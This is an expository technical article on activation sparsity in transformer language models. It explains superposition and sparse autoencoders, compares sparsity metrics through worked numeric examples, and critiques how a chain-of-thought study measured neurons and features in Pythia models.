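# Neuron activation sparsity under reasoning prompts and what it implies for interpretability

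## Neurons, features and reasoning prompts

Activation sparsity is the degree to which a few units of a neural network carry most of its activity on a given input while the rest stay close to zero. It matters in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, because a computation that involves a handful of units should be easier to trace than one that involves thousands. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) reported that activations in two language models became sparser when the prompt contained worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and took this as a sign of more interpretable computation. That claim depends on what "neuron", "feature" and "sparse" mean, and researchers use each term in more than one sense.

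### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 2,560 in Pythia-2.8B, the two models that Chen and colleagues studied. It then passes through 6 layers in the smaller model and 32 in the larger, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream carries each layer's output to the next but does no processing itself.

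Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (also called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The feed-forward part takes the stream vector x, after a normalisation step, and computes

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

where W₁ is a matrix of learned weights, b₁ a learned bias, and σ a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; Pythia uses a smoothed relative of it called GELU. A second matrix then shrinks a back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds the outcome to the stream. The vector a is typically four times as long as the stream vector, which gives about 2,048 entries per layer in Pythia-70M and 10,240 in Pythia-2.8B.

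For many researchers, a neuron is one entry of the feed-forward activation vector *a*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way in its study of seven Pythia models. Chen and colleagues instead use it for one of the 512 or 2,560 coordinates of the residual stream. These are different objects, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

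The reason is that σ acts on the entries of a one at a time, which gives those entries a special standing among all the directions in their space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and typically reserve the word "neuron" for directions in such a basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating its axes, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's outputs the same but change the number of active coordinates. For example, the vector (1, 0) has one active coordinate, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), which has two. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect sparsity in the stream, apart from quirks of the optimisation procedure. If a residual stream is sparse, the explanation must differ from the one for feed-forward neurons.

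### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as a text being in French. The field has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider several and lean towards calling a feature any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Most work nevertheless assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. One well-known piece of evidence is that in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The methods described below are based on this linear picture, although some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

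Features in language models rarely seem to have their own neurons, which makes it hard to interpret a model one neuron at a time. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Suppose a network with two neurons must represent red, green and blue. It can give red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are vectors of equal length 120 degrees apart. To find which colours are present, one takes the dot product of the stored vector with each direction, which measures how far the vector points that way, and then applies ReLU.

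| Amounts of red, green, blue | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With green alone, the overlap between directions produces false readings of −0.5 for red and blue, which ReLU removes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that recovery is then exact at every strength. With red and green together, the simple readout still identifies the right colours, but at half their true strength. With all three at equal strength, the directions cancel, and the result is indistinguishable from storing no colour at all. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) are also indistinguishable, because both are stored as (1/3, 0). Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the stored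 vector determines the colour if at most two of the three can be present at once. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active together.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first responds to all three colours and the second to green and blue. Red involves one neuron while green and blue involve two each, but these counts depend on the triangle's orientation relative to the axes. Rotating the triangle by 15 degrees would make every colour involve two neurons.

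Superposition is possible when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In such an arrangement, a single active feature will usually give both neurons nonzero values. A few active features can therefore activate many neurons, so counting active neurons does not show how many features are active.

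Polysemanticity does not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, one per neuron, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, although the features are still at right angles and rotating them back recovers both completely. This is especially relevant to the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary.

### The sparse autoencoder

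If activations are sums of a few feature directions, researchers can try to recover those directions from the activations. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on activations recorded from the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs mainly to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Chen and colleagues built on their approach.

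The first half of the SAE is the encoder. It takes an activation vector x and computes a code

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

which is longer than x. With a dictionary ratio of 4, the 2,560 coordinates of Pythia-2.8B's stream yield a code with 10,240 entries. These entries are the latents, and each is a candidate for a feature. After training, most of them are zero on any one input, which is why h bears the name sparse code.

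The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an activation vector:

x̂ = Dh

Each column of D is the direction for one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, so D is W transposed and the direction that detects a feature also rebuilds it.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

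L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. In the colour example, the code (0, 1, 0) rebuilds pure green perfectly, and so does (1, 2, 1), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but their L1 norms are 1 and 4, so the second term favours the code with a single active latent.

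The penalty also pushes latent values below their true strength. For pure green, the loss with only the green latent active at value s is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the green latent would be active at 0.95 of its true strength. A larger λ produces sparser codes and, as Cunningham and colleagues found, worse reconstructions. They also fix the length of each dictionary direction, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate.

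An SAE's training thus imposes the sparsity of its code. A second SAE trained with a higher λ will generally have fewer active latents for exactly the same model activations. Ordinary language-model training, by contrast, rewards correct next-token prediction and has no term that penalises active neurons, so if few neurons are active, that sparsity is a property of the model itself. Shi and colleagues also warn that an SAE can score well in evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

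### Reasoning prompts and activation patching

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two word problems. Their standard prompt begins with a solved example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the answer is 11. The next problem is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27, which is wrong. In the CoT prompt, the solved example also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then generates its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the right answer.

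Prompts can elicit such steps with either worked examples or a plain instruction, usually "Let's think step by step". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls these few-shot and zero-shot CoT, respectively. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit requests for reasoning later superseded the worked examples.

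A direct prompt elicits no reasoning steps. It may contain solved examples that give only the answers, as in the tennis-ball case, or just the question, as in the version Chen and colleagues used. A bare question is shorter than a few-shot CoT prompt and contains no examples or reasoning, and any of these differences could alter the activations.

In 2022 models, Wei and colleagues saw gains from CoT prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with the standard prompt. The text of the steps appeared to matter, since accuracy was about the same as with the standard prompt when the model had to print a row of dots instead of the steps, or give the steps after the answer. These tests rule out some simple explanations but do not identify a mechanism, and *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes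 the theoretical basis of the improvement as an open question. This is one reason to study what a CoT prompt does inside the model.

A difference in activations between two prompts need not affect the answer. Activation patching tests whether it does. Chen (2025) describes the procedure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* Researchers run the model on two inputs, A and B, and store the activations at a chosen layer. They then replace some of A's activations with the corresponding values from B and let the remaining layers run on the mixture. If the output differs clearly from the original output for A, for instance because the correct answer has become more probable, the replaced activations have a causal influence on it. With an SAE, researchers can patch a set of latents by encoding both activation vectors, copying the chosen entries from B's code into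 A's, and decoding the result. Decoding the whole code also replaces the original vector with an imperfect reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by adding to the original vector only the change caused by the swapped latents, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture.

Chen and colleagues claim that a reasoning prompt activates fewer neurons in their models (here, "neurons" means coordinates of the residual stream) and distributes them unevenly among features, so that some features depend on a few neurons and others on many. Are these claims true, and would such changes make the model easier to understand?

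## How the sparsity of activations is measured

To compare the sparsity of activations under two prompts, a researcher has to reduce each vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single score. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same two vectors in opposite orders. Some scores depend on the overall size of the numbers, while others depend only on how unevenly the activity is spread over the coordinates.

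### Counting the units below a cutoff

The simplest score is the share of units whose activation is close to zero. For a vector x with d coordinates and a cutoff ε, it is

S(x) = (number of coordinates with |xᵢ| ≤ ε) / d

Chen and colleagues use this score for the residual stream. They describe ε only as "a small positive threshold". A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the coordinates lie within ε of zero.

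The threshold score depends heavily on the scale of the vector. For example, with a cutoff of 0.5, the vector u = (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 because none of its coordinates are inactive. The vector v = u/10 = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 1 because all of them are, even though the relative sizes of the coordinates are the same as in u. A reasoning prompt that only shrank the residual-stream vector could therefore raise this score without concentrating activation in fewer units.

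Such shrinkage may hardly matter to the model. Each layer of Pythia first normalises the stream by subtracting the mean of the coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. Leaving aside the learned rescaling that follows, this turns both u and v into (2.65, −0.38, …, −0.38), so the next layer receives the same input in both cases. At the cutoff of 0.5, both now score 0.875, although their raw scores are as far apart as they can be. Scale still matters somewhat, because later layers add their outputs to the stream, and these change the direction of a short vector more easily than that of a long one.

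### Why exact zeros are common in some models and rare in others

The cutoff matters less when inactive units are exactly zero, as they are when the feed-forward layer's activation function σ is ReLU. In that case, one can count the nonzero entries.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured the percentage of nonzero feed-forward units in T5, an encoder-decoder language model. At random initialisation about half of the units were nonzero, as expected when positive and negative inputs are equally likely. After training, the average across layers was 2.7%, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. Each layer has 3,072 feed-forward units, so an average layer used about 83 of them per token. Wider models had a lower percentage of nonzero units but a higher number of them, so whether activations become sparser with width depends on which of the two is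 reported.

Li and colleagues also trained an image classifier on randomly assigned labels. When every label was random, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. Activations were also sparse when the images were random. The researchers suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, because they showed in a simplified model that the first gradient steps push activations down. A low count of active units therefore doesn't prove that the network has found meaningful structure in its data.

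Most current language models use smoother activation functions. Pythia's GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, which is common in newer models, is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both return exactly zero only when z is zero, apart from rounding.

| Input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |

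A unit with input −3 is inactive under GELU and active under SiLU if the cutoff is 0.01, but inactive under both if the cutoff is 0.15. Li and colleagues avoided this dependence on the cutoff in their image model by replacing GELU with ReLU, which lowered accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Making that replacement in a trained model would change the model being studied.

Gated layers complicate the matter further. According to Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, they predominate in current language models. A gated layer computes two vectors from its input x and multiplies them entry by entry:

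i = (Wᵤx) ⊙ σ(W_g x)

The second factor is the gate. An entry of i is exactly zero only if one of its two factors is, which almost never happens in these layers, though many entries are close to zero.

One way to do without a cutoff is to count the feed-forward units with positive output. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, compute

A = Σₗ Σⱼ 1[aⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ > 0]

where aⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of unit j in layer l and the bracket contributes 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They sum over all layers and average over the tokens that the model generates. For a plain GELU layer, the output is positive exactly when the input is, so the count equals the number of units that ReLU would leave on.

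This count does not depend on scale, so u and v both get 8, but it treats an output of 0.001 the same as an output of 10. It also counts a GELU output of −0.159 as inactive, although that value is still multiplied by the unit's output weights and added to the stream. In a gated layer the error can be large. If the gate is 3 and the other factor is −2, the product is −6, a strong contribution that a count of positive products would miss and a count of positive gates would include. The formula in Yang and colleagues' paper has one input matrix where a gated layer has two, so it is unclear from the formula whether they counted positive products or positive gates.

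No activation function sets small entries of the residual stream to zero, so a coordinate is exactly zero only by coincidence. Any percentage of "inactive" coordinates therefore depends as much on the threshold ε as on the model, and interpreting it requires both the value of ε and the typical size of the activations.

### Measuring concentration

Other scores ignore scale and ask how much of the activity a few coordinates carry. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, rely mainly on Top-k energy, the share of the squared activation that belongs to the largest k% of the coordinates:

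Eₖ(x) = (sum of xᵢ² over the largest k%) / (sum of all xᵢ²)

In u, the largest coordinate contributes 16 of 23, or about 0.70. In v it contributes 0.16 of 0.23, the same share. The weakness of this score is that it ignores how the energy is distributed within the chosen group. With 2,560 coordinates and k = 10, the score is 1 whether a single coordinate carries all the energy or 256 coordinates carry it equally.

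Hoyer sparsity uses the whole vector. It compares the sum of the absolute values, ‖x‖₁, with the vector's ordinary length, ‖x‖₂:

Hoyer(x) = (√d − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The score is 0 when all coordinates have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. For u, the ratio ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is 11/√23 ≈ 2.29 and √d is about 2.83, so the score is 0.29. For v, both norms are ten times smaller, so the ratio is unchanged and the score is again 0.29.

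Effective rank expresses concentration as a number of coordinates. It first turns the squared activations into shares, pᵢ = xᵢ²/Σxⱼ², and then takes the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank equals m when m coordinates carry equal energy and the rest carry none. The participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is coordinate i's share of the energy, has the same property but gives more weight to the largest shares. Low values of either measure indicate sparse vectors. Jin and colleagues divide the effective rank by the number of coordinates, d, so it lies between 0 and 1.

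The table applies these scores to u, v and a third vector, w = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

| Score | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coordinates below 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Number of positive coordinates | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Energy in the largest coordinate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Effective rank | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5 |

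w is slightly sparser than u by Hoyer sparsity, but u is clearly sparser by energy, effective rank and participation ratio. The results differ because w has three idle coordinates, while u has one dominant coordinate and no idle ones. The description "a few units strongly active and the rest near zero" combines the two properties, and no single score in the table captures both.

These scores also need a baseline. A long vector of independent normal random numbers has about 28% of its energy in the top 5% of coordinates and 44% in the top 10%. Its Hoyer sparsity is about 0.20 and its effective rank is about 0.48 of d. In a transformer that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch, the top 5% held roughly 27.5% of the energy at initialisation, about the same as for random numbers. Finding 28% of the energy in 5% of the coordinates therefore doesn't show that activations are more concentrated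 than noise.

All the scores so far depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the vector (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) lowers its Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0 and raises its effective rank from 1 to 2. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a score that indicates concentrated activity there shows only that the activity lines up with the coordinates that training happened to produce.

Jin and colleagues also use one score that depends on scale, the average magnitude (1/d)Σ|xᵢ|, and read lower values as sparser. It is 1.375 for u and 0.1375 for v. They acknowledge this dependence on scale and compare scores only within one model, layer and token position, where they expect vectors to be of similar length. However, their mathematical account of how sparsity arises in training also uses average magnitude. In the early phase, weight decay (a standard training term that pulls weights towards zero)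 shrinks the whole vector. Uniform shrinkage lowers the average magnitude but leaves Top-k energy and Hoyer sparsity unchanged. For that phase, the proof therefore shows that the vector shrinks, but not that its magnitude becomes concentrated in fewer entries.

The name "effective rank" also refers to two different quantities. The formula above applies to the coordinates of one vector. Szatkowski and colleagues use an older definition by Roy and Vetterli, which is based on the entropy of the singular values of a matrix, here one that holds the activations for many inputs. It measures how many independent directions the activations span, regardless of the choice of axes. If eight inputs each activate a different one of eight coordinates, every vector has an effective rank of 1, but the matrix has an effective rank of 8. If all eight inputs produce the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), every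 vector has an effective rank of 8 and the matrix has an effective rank of 1.

Even within one paper, it can be unclear which formula was used. An appendix table by Jin and colleagues lists an average top-5% energy of 0.57 and an average effective rank of 0.67 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under their stated definitions, that top-5% energy limits the average effective rank to about 0.5, so they probably used a different variant of the formula for the table.

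### Removing small activations and watching the output

A small activation can still be important, because the weights that multiply it may be large. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore measure how many activations a model can lose before its performance suffers. Their "top-p" rule keeps the largest entries of a vector until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The absolute values in u total 11, so with p = 0.5 the rule keeps three of its eight coordinates, since 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 is the first sum above 5.5. It also keeps three coordinates of v. They apply the rule in all layers at once, lower p step by step, and record the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy. They call this share the critical sparsity.

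Critical sparsity depends strongly on which vector is thinned out. In the pretrained Gemma3-27B, it was 74% for the product vector i, 53% for the gate, 51% for the layer's input and 42% for the factor that the gate multiplies. The input is the closest of these to the residual stream, because the feed-forward layer reads it from the stream. Across the pretrained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the study, the feed-forward layers could do without 28% to 54% of their input coordinates. Thinning the input changed only what these layers read and left the residual stream itself intact.

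Critical sparsity has the advantage of a built-in cutoff, the point at which the model gets worse. But it is based on average accuracy over a set of tasks, and it varied considerably from task to task, so it does not measure how many units matter for a particular prompt. Even a high sparsity can leave many entries in place. At 74%, Gemma3-27B retains about 5,600 of the 21,504 entries in each layer, far too many for a person to examine one at a time. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that gates had about the same effective rank as the product vectors, although a much smaller share of gate entries could be removed without harming the model. They concluded that effective rank alone may not capture how many activations can be removed.

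### Counting active latents

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually report the number of nonzero entries in the code h, known as L0:

L0(h) = number of latents with hᵢ > 0

Because the encoder ends in a ReLU, inactive features are exactly zero, and L0 can be counted without a cutoff. But L0 depends on the SAE's L1 penalty as well as on the model. Chen and colleagues trained one SAE on activations from reasoning prompts and another on activations from direct prompts. A difference in L0 between two such SAEs could come from the activations or from the dictionaries. Separating the two would require encoding both sets of activations with the same SAE.

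L0 also depends on the scale of x. A latent whose direction has a dot product of 2 with x and whose bias is −0.5 has the value ReLU(2 − 0.5) = 1.5, so it counts as active. If x shrinks to a tenth of its size, the value becomes ReLU(0.2 − 0.5) = 0 and the latent is no longer counted, although the direction of x is unchanged. L0 counts a latent at 0.001 the same as one at 10, and it rises when the SAE splits a single feature into several latents that fire together. L0 does not measure how many neurons take part in a feature, which depends on the latent's direction in activation space.

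### One input across neurons, or one neuron across inputs

Activations can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The scores above summarise a row by measuring how many neurons are active on one input, which neuroscientists call population sparsity. One can also summarise a column by measuring how many inputs a given neuron is active on, which is lifetime sparsity.

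Average population sparsity and average lifetime sparsity are always equal when they are measured by counting active entries, because both averages use the total count across the same table of neurons and inputs. But their distributions can be completely different. Suppose there are four neurons and four inputs. In one case, each input activates a different neuron. In another, the same neuron is active on all four inputs and the other three never are. Population sparsity is 75% in both cases, but an active neuron identifies the input in the first case and carries no information about it in the second.

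Li and colleagues checked for this possibility in a pretrained T5 model. They recorded activations in the encoder's first feed-forward layer on 800 texts of 512 tokens each, or 409,600 token positions. A few neurons were active about half of the time, but 93.5% were active on less than 10% of the tokens. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of them. Different tokens therefore activated different small sets of neurons.

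*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) compares sparsity on single tokens with sparsity over whole sequences and batches. In the small models studied, the first and last layers showed distinctive and in many ways opposite patterns. Some units also turned off completely during training, and the paper presents evidence that training dynamics drive this, rather than accidents caused by outliers. A unit that is off for every input raises the population sparsity score for all of them without making the model respond more selectively to any one input.

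Lifetime sparsity of features, rather than of neurons, makes superposition possible. Chen and colleagues' threshold share measures population sparsity. Their reasoning prompt always begins with the same three worked examples, so it could in principle activate the same few coordinates for every problem. The population score would then be high, even though the active coordinates would reveal little about the problem. Checking whether this happens requires looking at the columns of the table.

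### Outliers, token positions and layers

A few very large coordinates can determine a concentration score almost by themselves. Suppose a stream vector has 2,560 coordinates, all of magnitude 1, so its Hoyer sparsity is 0. If one coordinate grows to 1,000 and the others stay the same, Hoyer sparsity rises to 0.95, the share of energy in the top 10% of coordinates rises from 0.10 to 0.998, and the effective rank falls from 2,560 to about 1.04. If that coordinate then drops to 100, Hoyer sparsity falls to 0.54, which might look like a large change in how the model distributes its activity.

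The outlier does not change the share of inactive coordinates when the threshold is applied to the raw vector, because every coordinate remains above 0.5. If the vector is normalised first, the outlier raises the standard deviation to about 20, which shrinks all the other coordinates to less than 0.1, and the share of inactive coordinates jumps from 0 to nearly 1. A cutoff set relative to the largest coordinate fails in the same way.

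Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a very small number of activations that were much larger than the others, in some cases 100,000 times as large. In LLaMA2-7B, they occurred only in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values stayed largely the same whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), summarizing these findings, notes that the values are also nearly constant through most intermediate layers and that they act as bias terms, a fixed offset that the model needs to work properly. A concentration score at one of these tokens mostly reflects that offset.

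Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that the same cause explains some unusually high sparsity values in the gates of Gemma3-27B. When one entry is enormous, the smallest entries are too small to change the sum at its numerical precision, so the top-p rule counts them as zeros even at p = 1, where it should remove nothing. A simple safeguard is to compute each score with and without the few largest coordinates and report both.

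Because massive activations sit at particular tokens, measured sparsity also depends on which token positions are included. Suppose the starting token has a sparsity score of 1 and every other token a score of 0.2. The average is 0.216 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 0.203 for one of 250, so the shorter prompt appears sparser even though its ordinary tokens have the same score. In this example, the bias would make the direct prompt appear sparser, since it is typically shorter. Other scores or other tokens could reverse the bias.

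Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only the final token of each prompt. Their formula averages over T positions, so T presumably runs over prompts rather than over the tokens of one prompt. But the vector at a single position depends partly on which token is there, so two prompts would differ simply because one ends in a question mark and the other in a colon. Yang and colleagues average over generated tokens, so their average covers the working in a CoT run but mainly the answer in a direct run.

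Sparsity also varies with depth. Li and colleagues found the first and last few layers denser than those in the middle. Jin and colleagues measured the last layer at the last input token, because the differences between their conditions were clearest in that layer. Chen and colleagues measured layer 2 in both Pythia models. That layer is near the beginning of the 32-layer model but at least a third of the way through the 6-layer one, so a difference in sparsity between the two could come from relative depth as well as size.

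## Features carried by few neurons and features spread over many

Two activation vectors with the same number of active neurons can contain very different features. For example, fifty active neurons may carry one feature each, or all fifty may carry a single feature together. Sparsity scores cannot be used to distinguish these cases, so Chen and colleagues also counted the neurons that take part in each feature.

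In the linear picture, a feature's direction has one weight for each neuron. The feature is localized if a few neurons hold nearly all of the direction's squared length, as in (1, 0, 0, 0), and distributed if many neurons share it, as in (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Gurnee and colleagues call a feature distributed whenever its direction does not coincide with a single neuron, but they distinguish between features that use two to five neurons, 10% to 20% of a layer, or the whole layer. Researchers have not agreed on how many neurons make a feature distributed rather than localized.

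Neurons can be polysemantic even when features are localized. For example, each of 100 neurons could respond to a different feature of Python code and a different feature of romance novels. All 100 neurons would be polysemantic, but each feature would be carried by only one of them. The model can still distinguish a neuron's two features, because a text is rarely both Python and romance, and other parts of the network can detect which it is.

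### Active neurons, active features and neurons per feature

It is easy to confuse the number of neurons active on an input, the number of features active on it, and the number of neurons each feature uses. In the table below, each pair of curly brackets lists the neurons that one active feature uses. All weights are positive, so no activations cancel.

| Active features | Neurons active | Features active | Neurons per feature |
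|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the lower three rows differs from the top row in exactly one quantity, which is possible because features can share neurons. If they couldn't, the number of active neurons would equal the number of active features times the number of neurons per feature, and any two of these quantities would determine the third. A prompt that lowers the number of active neurons may therefore have activated fewer features, features that use fewer neurons, or features that overlap more.

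The number of active neurons and the number of active features depend on the input, while the number of neurons per feature depends on each feature's direction, which is part of the trained model. In the linear picture, a prompt determines which features are active but doesn't change their directions. With a single SAE dictionary for both prompts, each latent would therefore have the same neuron count under both, and the average could change only if different latents were active. Chen and colleagues used two separate dictionaries, so the counts themselves can differ.

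### Three ways to count a feature's neurons

The quickest method is to look at the feature's direction w in an SAE dictionary and count the weights above a threshold θ:

n(θ) = number of neurons with |wᵢ| > θ

The direction (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which has length 1, has four neurons with weights above a threshold of 0.05, three above 0.2 and one above 0.5. Because the squared weights of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, fewer than 1/θ² neurons can have weights above a threshold θ. The limit is fewer than 100 neurons at a threshold of 0.1 and fewer than four at 0.5.

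Chen and colleagues report counts at thresholds from 0.0 to 1.0 but do not state in the text which quantity they compare with the threshold. If it is the weights of unit-length directions, the limits above apply and no neuron can exceed 1.0. If it is each weight multiplied by the latent's value, the count also rises when the feature is stronger, even though its direction stays the same.

In a second method, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as being in French, from the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe to k neurons and vary k. They take the smallest k at which the probe works well as the number of neurons that carry the property. Trying every set of k neurons is impractical, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. They therefore relied mostly on shortcuts, such as ranking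 neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the property. For small k, they also used an exact search with a time limit of one minute.

The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the score it has to reach. Gurnee and colleagues score probes by F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds. Averaged over models and features, with the best layer chosen each time, the better methods reached an F1 of about 0.83 with one neuron and about 0.89 to 0.91 with eight. One randomly chosen neuron reached 0.57, and eight reached 0.76. Eight random neurons would therefore pass a threshold of 0.75, so the number of neurons needed should be compared with a random baseline.

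The third method is to remove neurons, usually by fixing their activations at zero or at their average, and see when the model can no longer use the feature. Unlike the other two methods, it tests whether the neurons matter to the model's output. But redundancy complicates the result. When Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation, the model's performance at classifying those people barely changed. They suggest that the model had computed the fact earlier or stored it in several places.

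The three methods can give different counts for the same feature. Suppose four neurons each have an activation of 0.5 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and a later neuron detects the feature when their sum exceeds 1. The direction has four equal weights, so the weight count is four. Any one of the neurons predicts the feature perfectly, so the probe count is one. Removing one neuron leaves a sum of 1.5, which is still enough for detection, but removing two lowers the sum to 1, which is not, so the removal count is two. Any statement about how many neurons a feature uses therefore has to include the counting method.

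### Sparse probing in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues applied their probes to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These include both sizes that Chen and colleagues later studied, but Chen and colleagues counted residual-stream coordinates as neurons, while Gurnee and colleagues used feed-forward units after the GELU. The features fall into ten groups, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people, such as occupation. For each feature, layer and model, they trained probes with different values of k and tested them on unseen text.

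In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", which mean something different from their two words apart. For each compound, the data contained 2,000 passages that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with only one of its words in the right place. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. In a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases, so the features were less localized than the separation alone would suggest. One neuron in Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

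A single such neuron therefore does not identify a compound word. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but otherwise mostly to different phrases. Their summed activation separated "social security" almost completely from every other word combination in the sample. A probe needed only one neuron to detect the feature in the original data, but three to distinguish it from text in general. The number of neurons a probe needs thus depends on the examples without the feature as well as those with it.

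Even three neurons may be too few. One to five neurons usually stood out for each compound, but the top 50 in a layer all predicted it fairly well. The probes' error fell steadily as k grew and then leveled off. The researchers tentatively suggest that the value of k where this happened is the number of neurons the model really uses.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to represent a whole context. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Others responded to French text or to patent documents. Removing the French neuron from Pythia-70M raised the model's prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and hardly changed it for other languages. This is good evidence for a localized feature, because a probe and a removal test agree. It does not prove that the neuron responds to nothing else, since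 a random sample of text could miss a sufficiently rare second feature.

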